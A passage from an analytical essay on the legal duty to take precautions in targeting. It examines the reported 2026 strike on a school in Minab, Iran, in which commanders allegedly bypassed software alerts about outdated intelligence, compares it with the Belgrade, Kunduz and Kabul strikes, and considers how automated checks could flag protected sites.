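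On this view, a force should first measure how often a tool mistakes civilian objects for targets. Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, applies the argument to Minab in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), arguing that leaving the final decision to a person does not satisfy Article 57 if poorly validated software has filtered what that person sees. Human Rights Watch goes further in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), arguing that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behavior it does not sufficiently understand.

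The reply is that Article 57 requires people to verify "objectives" and doesn't mention tools. A commander can't be expected to audit software, and a bad tool need not cause a bad attack if analysts confirm every target in some other way. Israel has made roughly this argument about its own AI systems. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes standing procedures with several steps for confirming that a target is military, but also acknowledges the objection that rapid machine suggestions may leave too little room for human judgment.

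The strength of this reply depends on whether the confirmation is independent. If the tool and the analysts rely on the same eight-year-old database entry, the analysts will probably repeat the tool's mistake. The reply does show that Human Rights Watch's version is too broad, since a force could lawfully use a poorly understood program to sort photographs if nobody relied on it to decide what a building was. But once people rely on it for that decision, somebody in the force has to know how far they can trust it, though the commander need not test it personally.

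The most important figure for a warning tool is how often it misses a real school. A commander who doesn't know this has little reason to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a site is not a school.

The duty of constant care may extend these obligations further back in time. *Principle of precautions*, from NATO's cyber defense center (CCDCOE), defines the military operations the duty covers broadly, as movements, maneuvers and other activities of the armed forces. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* argues that the duty applies to much more than attacks and binds states outside the Protocol. If so, the duty could apply to the people who maintain a target database months before a war.

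### Must a force use a check that it has?

Someone who must do "everything feasible" needs a good reason to leave a working check switched off. What is feasible depends partly on the technical means available, so a force that buys a tool for comparing old records with new images probably has to meet a higher standard.

In *Algorithms of war* (2023), Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, emphasize that decisions must rest on all available sources, including the internet. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who observed that journalists had identified the Minab school as civilian from open sources alone, which makes it hard to believe that the military could not have done so.

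Boothby makes a similar argument about human error. The Manual lists measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red teams, among precautions that the law does not require. Boothby replies in the Lieber Institute commentary that if a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and that a measure reduces that bias, taking feasible precautions should include using the measure. The same reasoning would apply to a software check with a proven benefit.

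However, the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, part of the Red Cross's legal casebook, says that the meaning of "feasible" is often controversial in practice and can depend on the target's importance and urgency. Checking targets and clearing false alarms both take time. To use invented numbers, suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets a day and spends two minutes checking each one. If 5 percent of the checks produce a false alarm that takes an analyst 30 minutes to clear, the checks take about 33 hours of work a day and the false alarms another 25. Seven or eight people could do this in ordinary shifts, which is a small burden for a large military if the checks find even an occasional school. For an infantry platoon under mortar fire, however, two minutes may be far too long.

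The claim is therefore strong for planned strikes and weak for some urgent ones. It also doesn't mean that every force must buy such a tool or use one that doesn't work. A commander whose scouts have watched a building all week may learn little from another search of old records.

Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that AI is making targeting law more mechanical and objective. A compulsory check could have this effect. Investigators could more easily establish whether staff had done what was required, but staff might come to think the law required only the check.

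### Must someone resolve a flag before the attack?

A flag is part of the information available to the person deciding whether to attack. An officer who closes it without reading it will find it hard to claim a good-faith judgment based on that information. If the flag suggests that the target is a school, it concerns a type of building that Article 52(3) specifically names. The Lieber Institute's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* raises the question of what should count as "information" when machines gather and combine the data. However that is answered, it would be odd to count a machine's output when it supports an attack but not when it indicates doubt.

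But in law, the doubt that matters is the decision-maker's, and a flag may or may not justify it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database lists 1,000 buildings as barracks, but 20 are really schools. A tool correctly flags 18 of the schools and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 barracks. About 73 percent of its flags are false, but a flagged building still has a 27 percent chance of being a school, up from 2 percent before the check. If a commander dismissed every flag because most are false, more than one in four strikes on flagged buildings would, on average, hit a school.

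Most people would call a 27 percent chance of bombing a school a substantial doubt, so even under the British reading someone should look into it. If the tool had flagged 500 of the barracks instead of 49, the chance would be only about 3.5 percent, and a quick look at a recent image might be enough. A flag also deserves more weight when it matches a school that analysts have already verified than when it rests on a shape in a blurry photograph.

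The claim is right if "resolve" means considering the flag and having a person make whatever further checks its strength and the circumstances justify, but not if it means removing all doubt. Neither the Pentagon nor Britain accepts a rule that strict, and few attacks would satisfy it.

### A flag an hour before the strike

An aircraft is due to bomb the listed barracks in an hour when the tool displays its notice about the playground and the list entry, which is eight years old. The building endangers nobody and will still be there tomorrow. The officer can ask an analyst for newer images, search public maps for a school at that address, and request a drone to watch the entrance. These steps are clearly feasible. The officer should also tell the commander, who can postpone the strike.

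If the building is a working school with no military use, the commander must cancel. If the army has taken it over and the pupils have left, the attack can probably go ahead. If soldiers occupy one wing while lessons continue in the other, the building may be a military objective, but the commander has to include the children in the proportionality assessment and consider striking when the children are at home. If nobody has an answer after an hour, the commander should suspend the attack. Delay would do little harm here, so going ahead would be difficult to justify under either the Protocol or the Manual.

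If the building might instead be a hospital, the commander would need evidence of military use and would also have to make sure that the occupants had received a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to respond. An hour could be too short, in which case the strike would have to wait.

### A flag seconds before the strike

If the same notice appears five seconds before the pilot releases the bomb, nobody has time to investigate, but there may still be time to stop. For a planned strike on a building that poses no immediate threat, the commander can usually suspend the attack and then take the steps described above. Suspending it is harder to require if a second approach would expose the aircraft to serious danger, because what is feasible depends partly on the risk to the attacker's own forces.

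If soldiers inside the building are firing at friendly troops, however, their fire is strong evidence that the building is in military use, whatever it was before. The Manual also recognizes that troops in contact with the enemy may need to respond immediately, which limits the precautions they can take. The flag still matters, because children may be inside. A commander might have to use a smaller weapon, or pull the troops back if that is possible and the expected harm from an attack would be excessive.

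If a missile is already in flight, the duty to cancel the attack depends on what has become apparent about the target. A "possible playground" flag probably does not make it apparent that the target is a school. A confirmed match with a school on the no-strike list could, and anyone with the authority and ability to divert the missile would then have to. If nobody can divert it, the operator has no further way to comply.

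The force may still have broken the law earlier. In this example, staff could have compared the month-old image with the database entry well before the aircraft took off. The Department of Defense said in 2023 that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance". Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse. Both can be true, because some targets leave no time to verify them, but the attacker chooses when to bomb a building that has stood in the same place for years.

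## Why did earlier warnings not stop the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American target records still listed it as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the change years earlier, and the software that staff used to prepare targets reportedly warned that the intelligence was old.

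*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so most of what is known about events inside the US military comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The building's history is much better established because anyone can check it against satellite images.

### From naval base to school

Images from 2013 show the school and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022 more walls went up around another building, now a medical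 clinic, so by 2026 the old compound contained at least two protected sites.

Other signs of the school were just as public. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report from September, mentions sports markings on the ground. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

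In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. UN investigators later found no evidence that anyone was using the Minab school for military purposes.

### The 2019 note

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

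That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the one that commands also query to start their no-strike lists.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Outdated target data was a problem before the Iran war. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the data was 10 or even 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a Defense Intelligence Agency spokesperson did not address them directly and instead described its analysts' work as thorough.

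MARS, a newer database, might have prevented the mistake, but only if it had imported notes from the tool the analyst used. Without them, it could have carried over the same wrong entry.

Minab was also easy to neglect. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do it. He still said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

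The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence and the play area were already there. Newer imagery would have helped, but a careful look at the old imagery might have been enough to show that the database entry was wrong.

### The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed

The second warning came from the targeting software. The New Arab reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials had ignored repeated prompts from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's later CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, says senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war,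 and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

These alerts were flags, since staff could go ahead without resolving them. They were also less informative than the analyst's 2019 note, which concerned this particular building. An officer who sees an alert about old intelligence learns that an entry could be wrong, but the same may be true of hundreds of other entries. If the alert had included the note, the officer would also have known what had probably changed.

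CNN's account depends on anonymous sources, and Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about it. But the account is consistent with what a US official defending the military told Cohen, which was that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

### Did anyone vet the target?

Vetting is optional, but it should have been a good chance to catch the mistake. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. That is evidence of normal practice, but it doesn't show what Central Command did.

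Albergotti's sources say people check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and normally send any site that looks odd for closer review with computer-vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. It is also unclear whether anyone requested this review at Minab. This process is weak because the software best at finding subtle changes is used only after a person has noticed something.

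Part of the confusion is that a "review" could mean formal vetting by the intelligence agencies or only a final check by the command's own staff. The right fix depends on which took place. If Central Command skipped vetting, requiring it for old entries might have saved the school. If the agencies did vet the site, they either missed the 2019 note or saw it and failed to act on it, and repeating the same vetting might have failed too.

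### The strike and its victims

According to Amnesty International (2026), US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran puts the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 a.m., during the school week.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's account that two munitions hit the school a short interval apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. In its own investigation, Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighboring compound.

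The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or blast from a strike next door. A more accurate weapon would therefore not have helped, and a collateral damage estimate probably would not have either.

There is no final count of the dead. Published totals run from 156 to 182, and the most recent are mostly near the bottom of that range. O'Connor and Amnesty both give 156, including 120 children according to O'Connor and more than 120 according to Amnesty. The UN mission's figure is at least 156. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. The number 168 comes from Iranian state media, but news organizations disagree about what it covers. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total, while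 Cohen reports 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.

### What investigators have concluded

The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard check of what a strike hit and how badly. Cohen's sources said these stages already indicated that the United States was responsible. A military investigation reached the same preliminary finding, The Intercept reported on 11 March. The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April.

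In July Central Command was still holding the report. Cohen's sources also complained that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. In that stage analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the agency's third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director was later fired.

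A US official gave Cohen a different explanation. The official said the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed an independent body with no part in the strike, and that the delay after April was due to the need to look further into the causes. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the faulty database, from leading the inquiry, but a weaker reason for publishing nothing. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that about two dozen Democratic senators had asked for an unclassified account. Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

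Human rights investigators have been more definite. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because US forces knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian object. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that the mission called the school "clearly identifiable". A White House spokesperson replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the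 mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified that intelligence. The leaks about databases do not explain this finding, but it could fit with the outdated entry. Planners might have taken the building from an old list and then received a report that a commander was there, which would have made the target seem more valuable and more urgent.

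### How much did AI contribute?

Two accounts of the unreleased Pentagon investigation include AI among the causes. According to Chennamkulath's summary, Bloomberg's sources described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists old intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's Maven. The headline is stronger than the findings, in which reliance on the software is one of three contributing causes.

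Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed human error. They said that the base would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the United States had built up over decades, and that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They also said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither. Albergotti thinks that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain the lists. That seems right for a system that searches the internet or compares images, but it would not be true of one that only reads the lists.

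The reports also differ on what the AI did. The Decoder writes that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Even if The Decoder is right, the Minab site may have come from the old list. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

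These accounts conflict less than they seem. People made the wrong entry, failed to correct it and reportedly bypassed the alerts. But Maven could have contributed without proposing the site, because it lets staff turn database entries into strike plans in minutes. More than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance, but someone still had to check them all. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets and that mistakes will follow. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm researcher, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks.

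The entry stayed wrong for about a decade, mostly in peacetime, even though people reviewed the building several times. This is the best argument against blaming speed, since slower planning in February might have produced one more review that changed nothing. The strongest evidence that speed mattered is CNN's report that commanders bypassed the alerts because they were in a hurry. If both arguments are right, slow and careless record-keeping created the error, and the rush removed one of the last chances to find it. Maven probably made the rush easier, but the evidence that staff trusted its output too much is still second-hand.

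### What changed afterwards

One reported change at Central Command was tighter secrecy. Cohen's sources say the command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews with the people involved and let only a handful of officers see it. Those interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. O'Connor reports that US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month.

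After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon also announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder links this to some targeting experts' hope that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir is making a similar case to its customers, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features, "so they don't get them".

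An automatic comparison would address the first failure at Minab, in which information about the school never reached the people who needed it. It would do less about the second failure, in which commanders reportedly had a warning and went ahead with the strike.

### What could a stronger warning have changed?

Without the Pentagon's report, any answer is inference from what officials have told reporters.

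The 2019 note did not reach the people preparing the strike. Connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have produced at least a flag, and possibly a corrected entry. A correction should have moved the school from the target list to the no-strike list long before the war, and nobody would have needed to contest the target on the day of the strike.

A better flag might also have been harder to bypass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command has 1,000 targets, the intelligence on 600 of them is old, and five of those 600 are schools or clinics. An alert that reports only the age of the intelligence appears 600 times, and each flagged site has less than a 1 percent chance of being protected. At half an hour per site, checking them all takes 300 hours. Suppose instead that a tool compares target entries with analysts' notes, public maps and recent images, and flags 20 sites, including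 four of the five protected ones. Each flagged site then has a 20 percent chance of being protected, and staff can check all 20 in 10 hours.

A commander in a hurry could easily dismiss the 600 vague alerts as routine, but would find it much harder to defend dismissing 20 specific ones. A large military that chose when to start the war could manage even the 300 hours of work, since about 40 people could do it in one day.

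If the tool had contested the target, an officer would have had to answer an objection such as "Entry over ten years old; analyst reported a change of use in 2019; play area visible since 2017." To answer honestly, the officer would have needed to look at the building. But if senior commanders wanted speed above all, staff could have pasted the same answer into every file. Investigators could still have used the record to see who dismissed the objection and on what grounds.

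Whether a hold would have worked depends mainly on who could release it. CNN's sources say that senior commanders decided to bypass the alerts. If those commanders or their subordinates could also have released the holds, they would probably have done so in bulk. An analyst outside the command with access to the 2019 note would have had a better chance of stopping the strike. The military disadvantage of waiting seems small if the site was just one more building at a naval base. If planners believed that a senior commander was inside, they would have pressed much harder for release.

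Even if the strike on the school had been put on hold, the base buildings next door would have stayed on the target list. Planners would then have had to estimate how much danger strikes on those buildings would pose to children in the school, and the obvious precaution would have been to strike when the school was empty.

Having the tool refuse targets would probably have helped least. A rule against striking listed schools would not have applied, because the database did not list this one. A rule against using old intelligence would have covered the school, but it might also have blocked hundreds of genuine military targets, and commanders in a rush would probably have worked around it. A narrower rule could have blocked any target that an analyst had reported as a school, but only if someone had first connected the two systems. Once they were connected, a flag with the analyst's note attached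 might have been enough.

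## What happened when people objected to earlier strikes?

In at least two earlier strikes, as in Minab, somebody on the American side knew something that should have prevented the attack. In 1999 an intelligence officer spent about a week telling colleagues that a target in Belgrade was the wrong building. In 2015 a headquarters in Afghanistan had a hospital on its no-strike list, and it received the hospital's coordinates as a target one minute before the attack.

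### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists and injuring 20 staff. The crew hit the building they were aiming at, but planners had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military purchasing agency, which stood about 300 meters away.

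Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. An intelligence officer had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates, and none of the three maps on hand showed the agency. Pickering (1999), in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*, told the Chinese government that the officer took the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets.

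Staff then checked the result against several databases, including a "no-hit list" of buildings to avoid. All of them put the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and the phone book and a 1997 intelligence report both gave its correct address, but nobody had updated the databases. Reviewers at European Command also only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the ones a mapping analyst had entered, so the two were bound to agree.

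China never fully accepted this account. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) said the embassy had "unmistakable symbols", but Pickering said satellite images showed no flags or seals.

The officer who raised the doubt did not work on targeting. Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, reports that he was on loan to the CIA from another agency and knew Belgrade. He heard about the target by chance and remembered that the purchasing agency was a block away. FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a media watchdog's summary of the newspaper's inquiry, says he first called an official at the government's mapping agency eight days before the strike. The official tried but failed to arrange a meeting between him and the officer who had located the target. The official then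 sent him six more images, which convinced him that it was the wrong building.

On 4 May, three days before the strike, he phoned an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found more support for his view, but he left for a training course without passing it on. According to Tenet, he didn't yet know that the building was on the target list. He found out when he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, and the strike was that night. He couldn't reach the first officer in Naples, and a second one told him the aircraft was already on its way.

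The bombs fell at 5:46 p.m. Washington time, so if his office was in the Washington area, he had less than six hours, though Dejevsky puts the last call in the morning. Tenet said senior managers might have been able to intervene, but nobody brought the problem to them.

The second call failed partly because the two sides understood it differently. The officers in Europe said they took him to mean that the building might not be the agency's headquarters but was still one of its legitimate targets. According to FAIR's summary of their account, his questions did not "sound grave enough" to take the target off the list. He had no authority to review targets, and he never suspected that the building was an embassy, so he couldn't give the reason that would have alarmed everyone. His doubt should still have been enough to stop the strike, because if the purchasing agency was somewhere else, nobody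 knew what this building was and the planners had no basis for bombing it.

Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee that heard Tenet, argued that stopping the strike this way would not have shown that the system worked, because the officer had become involved almost by accident. Hamre, then the deputy secretary of defense, proposed a more dependable safeguard in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999). He suggested that the target folder state how the analyst found the location, with a higher standard for city office buildings than for something as recognizable as an oil refinery. He said that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had disclosed the method. A note that the location was estimated from house numbers on another street would have been hard to ignore, though this is easy to say in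 hindsight.

The CIA later commended the officer who had objected. Swan (2000), in *CIA-Embassy*, reports that it fired one employee and punished six others.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In Kunduz, the protected-site data was correct. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) sent the coordinates of its trauma center to American and NATO commands on 29 September 2015, the day after the Taliban took control of most of the city. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the military had properly entered the hospital on the no-strike list. An American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital four days after MSF sent the coordinates.

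In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, Campbell (2015), who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described how the crew came to attack the hospital. He said the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without a normal briefing or the no-strike data. Its electronics then failed in flight, so it could no longer send video or messages. The crew also believed someone had fired a missile at them, and they moved about eight miles from the city, where their sensors were less accurate.

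Afghan troops were planning to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they thought the insurgents held. An American controller on the ground gave the crew the right coordinates, but the aircraft was away from its usual orbit, and at that distance its system placed them in an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building matching the description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, the same coordinates correctly pointed to the intelligence headquarters, but the crew kept relying on the description. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. Either the change in where the coordinates pointed or the lack of hostile activity could have prompted someone to ask whether this was the right building.

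One minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. The staff there had the no-strike list and knew where the hospital was, but did not notice that the two locations matched. They also thought the troops on the ground needed support immediately. Anyone at Bagram who compared the coordinates with the list could presumably have told the crew to wait, without having to overcome a superior's resistance or prove a suspicion.

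The firing began at 2:08 a.m. MSF raised the first objection at about 2:19, when it started calling American officials to say that its hospital was under attack. MSF was certain of this but had no direct way to stop the gunship. CENTCOM says that it was at first unclear who was attacking the hospital, and that officials relayed the messages through several levels of command. The firing lasted about 29 minutes, roughly 18 of them after the first call. The two official accounts differ on how it ended. CENTCOM says the ground commander realized the mistake and halted the strike, while Campbell says the aircraft had already stopped firing when commanders understood what had happened. The investigation counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised the figure to 42.

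Campbell said that one contributing failure was the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the no-strike list. According to the Portland Press Herald, General Joseph Votel said that the military now requires no-strike data to be loaded into aircraft in advance. Preloaded data would help when communications fail, as they did here, but the check has to cover the building the crew is aiming at. A check of the intended target would have found a former intelligence headquarters about 400 meters from a hospital, and the crew could still have fired on the hospital.

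### Aid workers in Kabul and Gaza

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike destroyed a white Toyota in a residential courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The military said it had stopped an imminent attack on the airport. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul*, written soon afterwards, identifies the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for 14 years for Nutrition and Education International, a US-registered food charity. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the "explosives" Ahmadi had loaded into the car were jugs of water.

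American forces had watched the car for about eight hours. One of its stops was the charity's office, which the Pentagon appears to have recorded only as an "unknown compound". The charity could have explained who Ahmadi was, and parts of the US government may also have had relevant files, since his employer had reportedly applied for his family to resettle in America. Just Security asked the Pentagon whether any of this information reached the people watching the car.

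The Defense Department's inspector general later cited confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. But the department classified the investigation report, so outsiders cannot use it to learn who had doubts, when they raised them, or whether they could have stopped the strike.

When the car reached the courtyard, there was little time left to reconsider. US officials said the drone operator saw one adult man there and judged with "reasonable certainty" that no civilians would die. According to press reports, children had come out to greet Ahmadi at the gate. A warning would have been more useful hours earlier, when the car was parked at the charity's office. It would have offered an innocent explanation for the stops and the containers, though it would not have proved that the driver was harmless. Checking the car's final position against a list of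 protected buildings would have missed the link to the charity, because that link came from where the car had been earlier.

Israeli forces struck a convoy of another food charity, World Central Kitchen, in Gaza in April 2024. Just Security describes the convoy as visibly marked. As in Kunduz, the charity's location data did not reach the people who fired. But a convoy is harder to protect than a hospital because an entry giving its position may be useless within half an hour. The people controlling the weapon need the convoy's route and timing while it is moving.

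### When a doubt did stop an attack

Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he decided against an attack in Afghanistan in 2010. He and a wingman were flying F-16s over an Army convoy when it came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. The attackers had rocket-propelled grenades and heavy machine guns. Dropping 500-pound bombs on the buildings would have been lawful, in his view, because American troops were under attack. But he expected the bombs to also destroy neighboring buildings and kill an unknown number of civilians.

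The two pilots did not drop their bombs. Cantwell could see that the enemy fire was not destroying vehicles or killing anyone, and better-suited help was nearby. An AC-130 arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions.

Cantwell did not have to persuade anybody in Naples, because he was the one who had the doubt, could see the target and controlled the weapon. Waiting seemed acceptable. The military lawyer who stopped the shot at Mullah Omar in 2001 was also in a position to be heard.

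Cases like Cantwell's rarely become public, because an attack that never happens causes no casualties and usually gives no one a reason to open an inquiry. If an analyst raises a doubt and a planner drops the target, the only record may be a line in a classified file. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the analyst was right or the building was a legitimate target. Cantwell's story is public because he chose to tell it, and it rests on his memory.

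Hamre told Congress that American forces had attacked more than 900 targets in the Yugoslav campaign and caused unintended damage 30 times, but he gave no figure for targets that planners had dropped because someone objected. It is therefore unclear whether objections were usually heeded, with the Belgrade officer's a rare exception, or often ignored.

These cases can therefore show how objections fail, but not how often. They also can't isolate the effect of authority, because Cantwell and the officer who called Naples differed in other ways. Cantwell had more authority, but he also had a clearer view and an alternative to bombing. Their objections differed too, since Cantwell was worried about the neighbors, while the officer thought the target itself was wrong. A force that wanted better evidence could record every objection, including those that led to a cancellation, and what happened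 to the target.

### Which failures could an automated warning address?

| Strike | Where the information stopped | Automated check that might have helped | What people would still have had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Nobody entered the new address, and the officer's doubt stayed among working-level staff | Compare the target with diplomatic lists and show how the analyst located it | Postpone the strike until someone identified the building |
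| Kunduz | The list was not on the aircraft, and headquarters missed the match | Compare the list with the building in the crew's sights | Tell the crew to hold fire |
| Kabul | The drone team apparently did not know that the compound was a charity's office | Identify each place where the car stopped | Reconsider what was in the containers |
| World Central Kitchen | The location data did not reach those who fired | Show registered aid convoys on the operator's map | Keep the route current and act on it |

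Software is most likely to help when the data is correct but has not reached the people who need it. At Kunduz, a computer could have compared the coordinates in well under a second, without any AI. But the data link had failed, so unless the check ran on the aircraft, someone at Bagram would have had to type in the coordinates the crew gave.

Missing data is a harder problem. In Belgrade, staff ran a check, but it found nothing because the databases repeated the same old address, and another program reading those databases would have found nothing either. A phone book would have been a separate source, but software would still have had to turn a street address into a point on the map, the step the human analyst got wrong. Digital maps make this much easier now, at least in well-mapped cities. Looking for markings would probably have helped less, since CENTCOM says the Kunduz hospital had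 no recognized medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

Software can only partly make up for a lack of authority. A tool could have sent the Belgrade officer's doubt directly to whoever could suspend the strike, labeled "identity of target disputed", so that less depended on how serious he sounded on the phone. But a warning that commanders can dismiss without answering has no more authority than he did, and commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed such warnings.

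Most of the useful facts existed well before the final minutes. Planners worked on the Belgrade target in mid-April, three weeks before the strike, and MSF sent its coordinates four days before its hospital was attacked. A program could repeat its check whenever a target or a protected-site record changed, while there was still time to investigate. It could also help during an attack. When MSF called Bagram, officers first had to work out who was firing on the hospital. A system that compared the no-strike list with every strike in progress might have shown them within seconds, but someone would still have had to reach the crew by radio.

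## Can software tell that a site may be protected?

Software can look a site up in a list or on a map, or it can try to recognize the site from pictures and text. Looking it up works well if somebody has recorded the site correctly. Recognition can find a school that nobody has recorded, but it makes more mistakes. Most published accuracy figures come from tests that differ from targeting in important ways.

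### Searching lists within a radius

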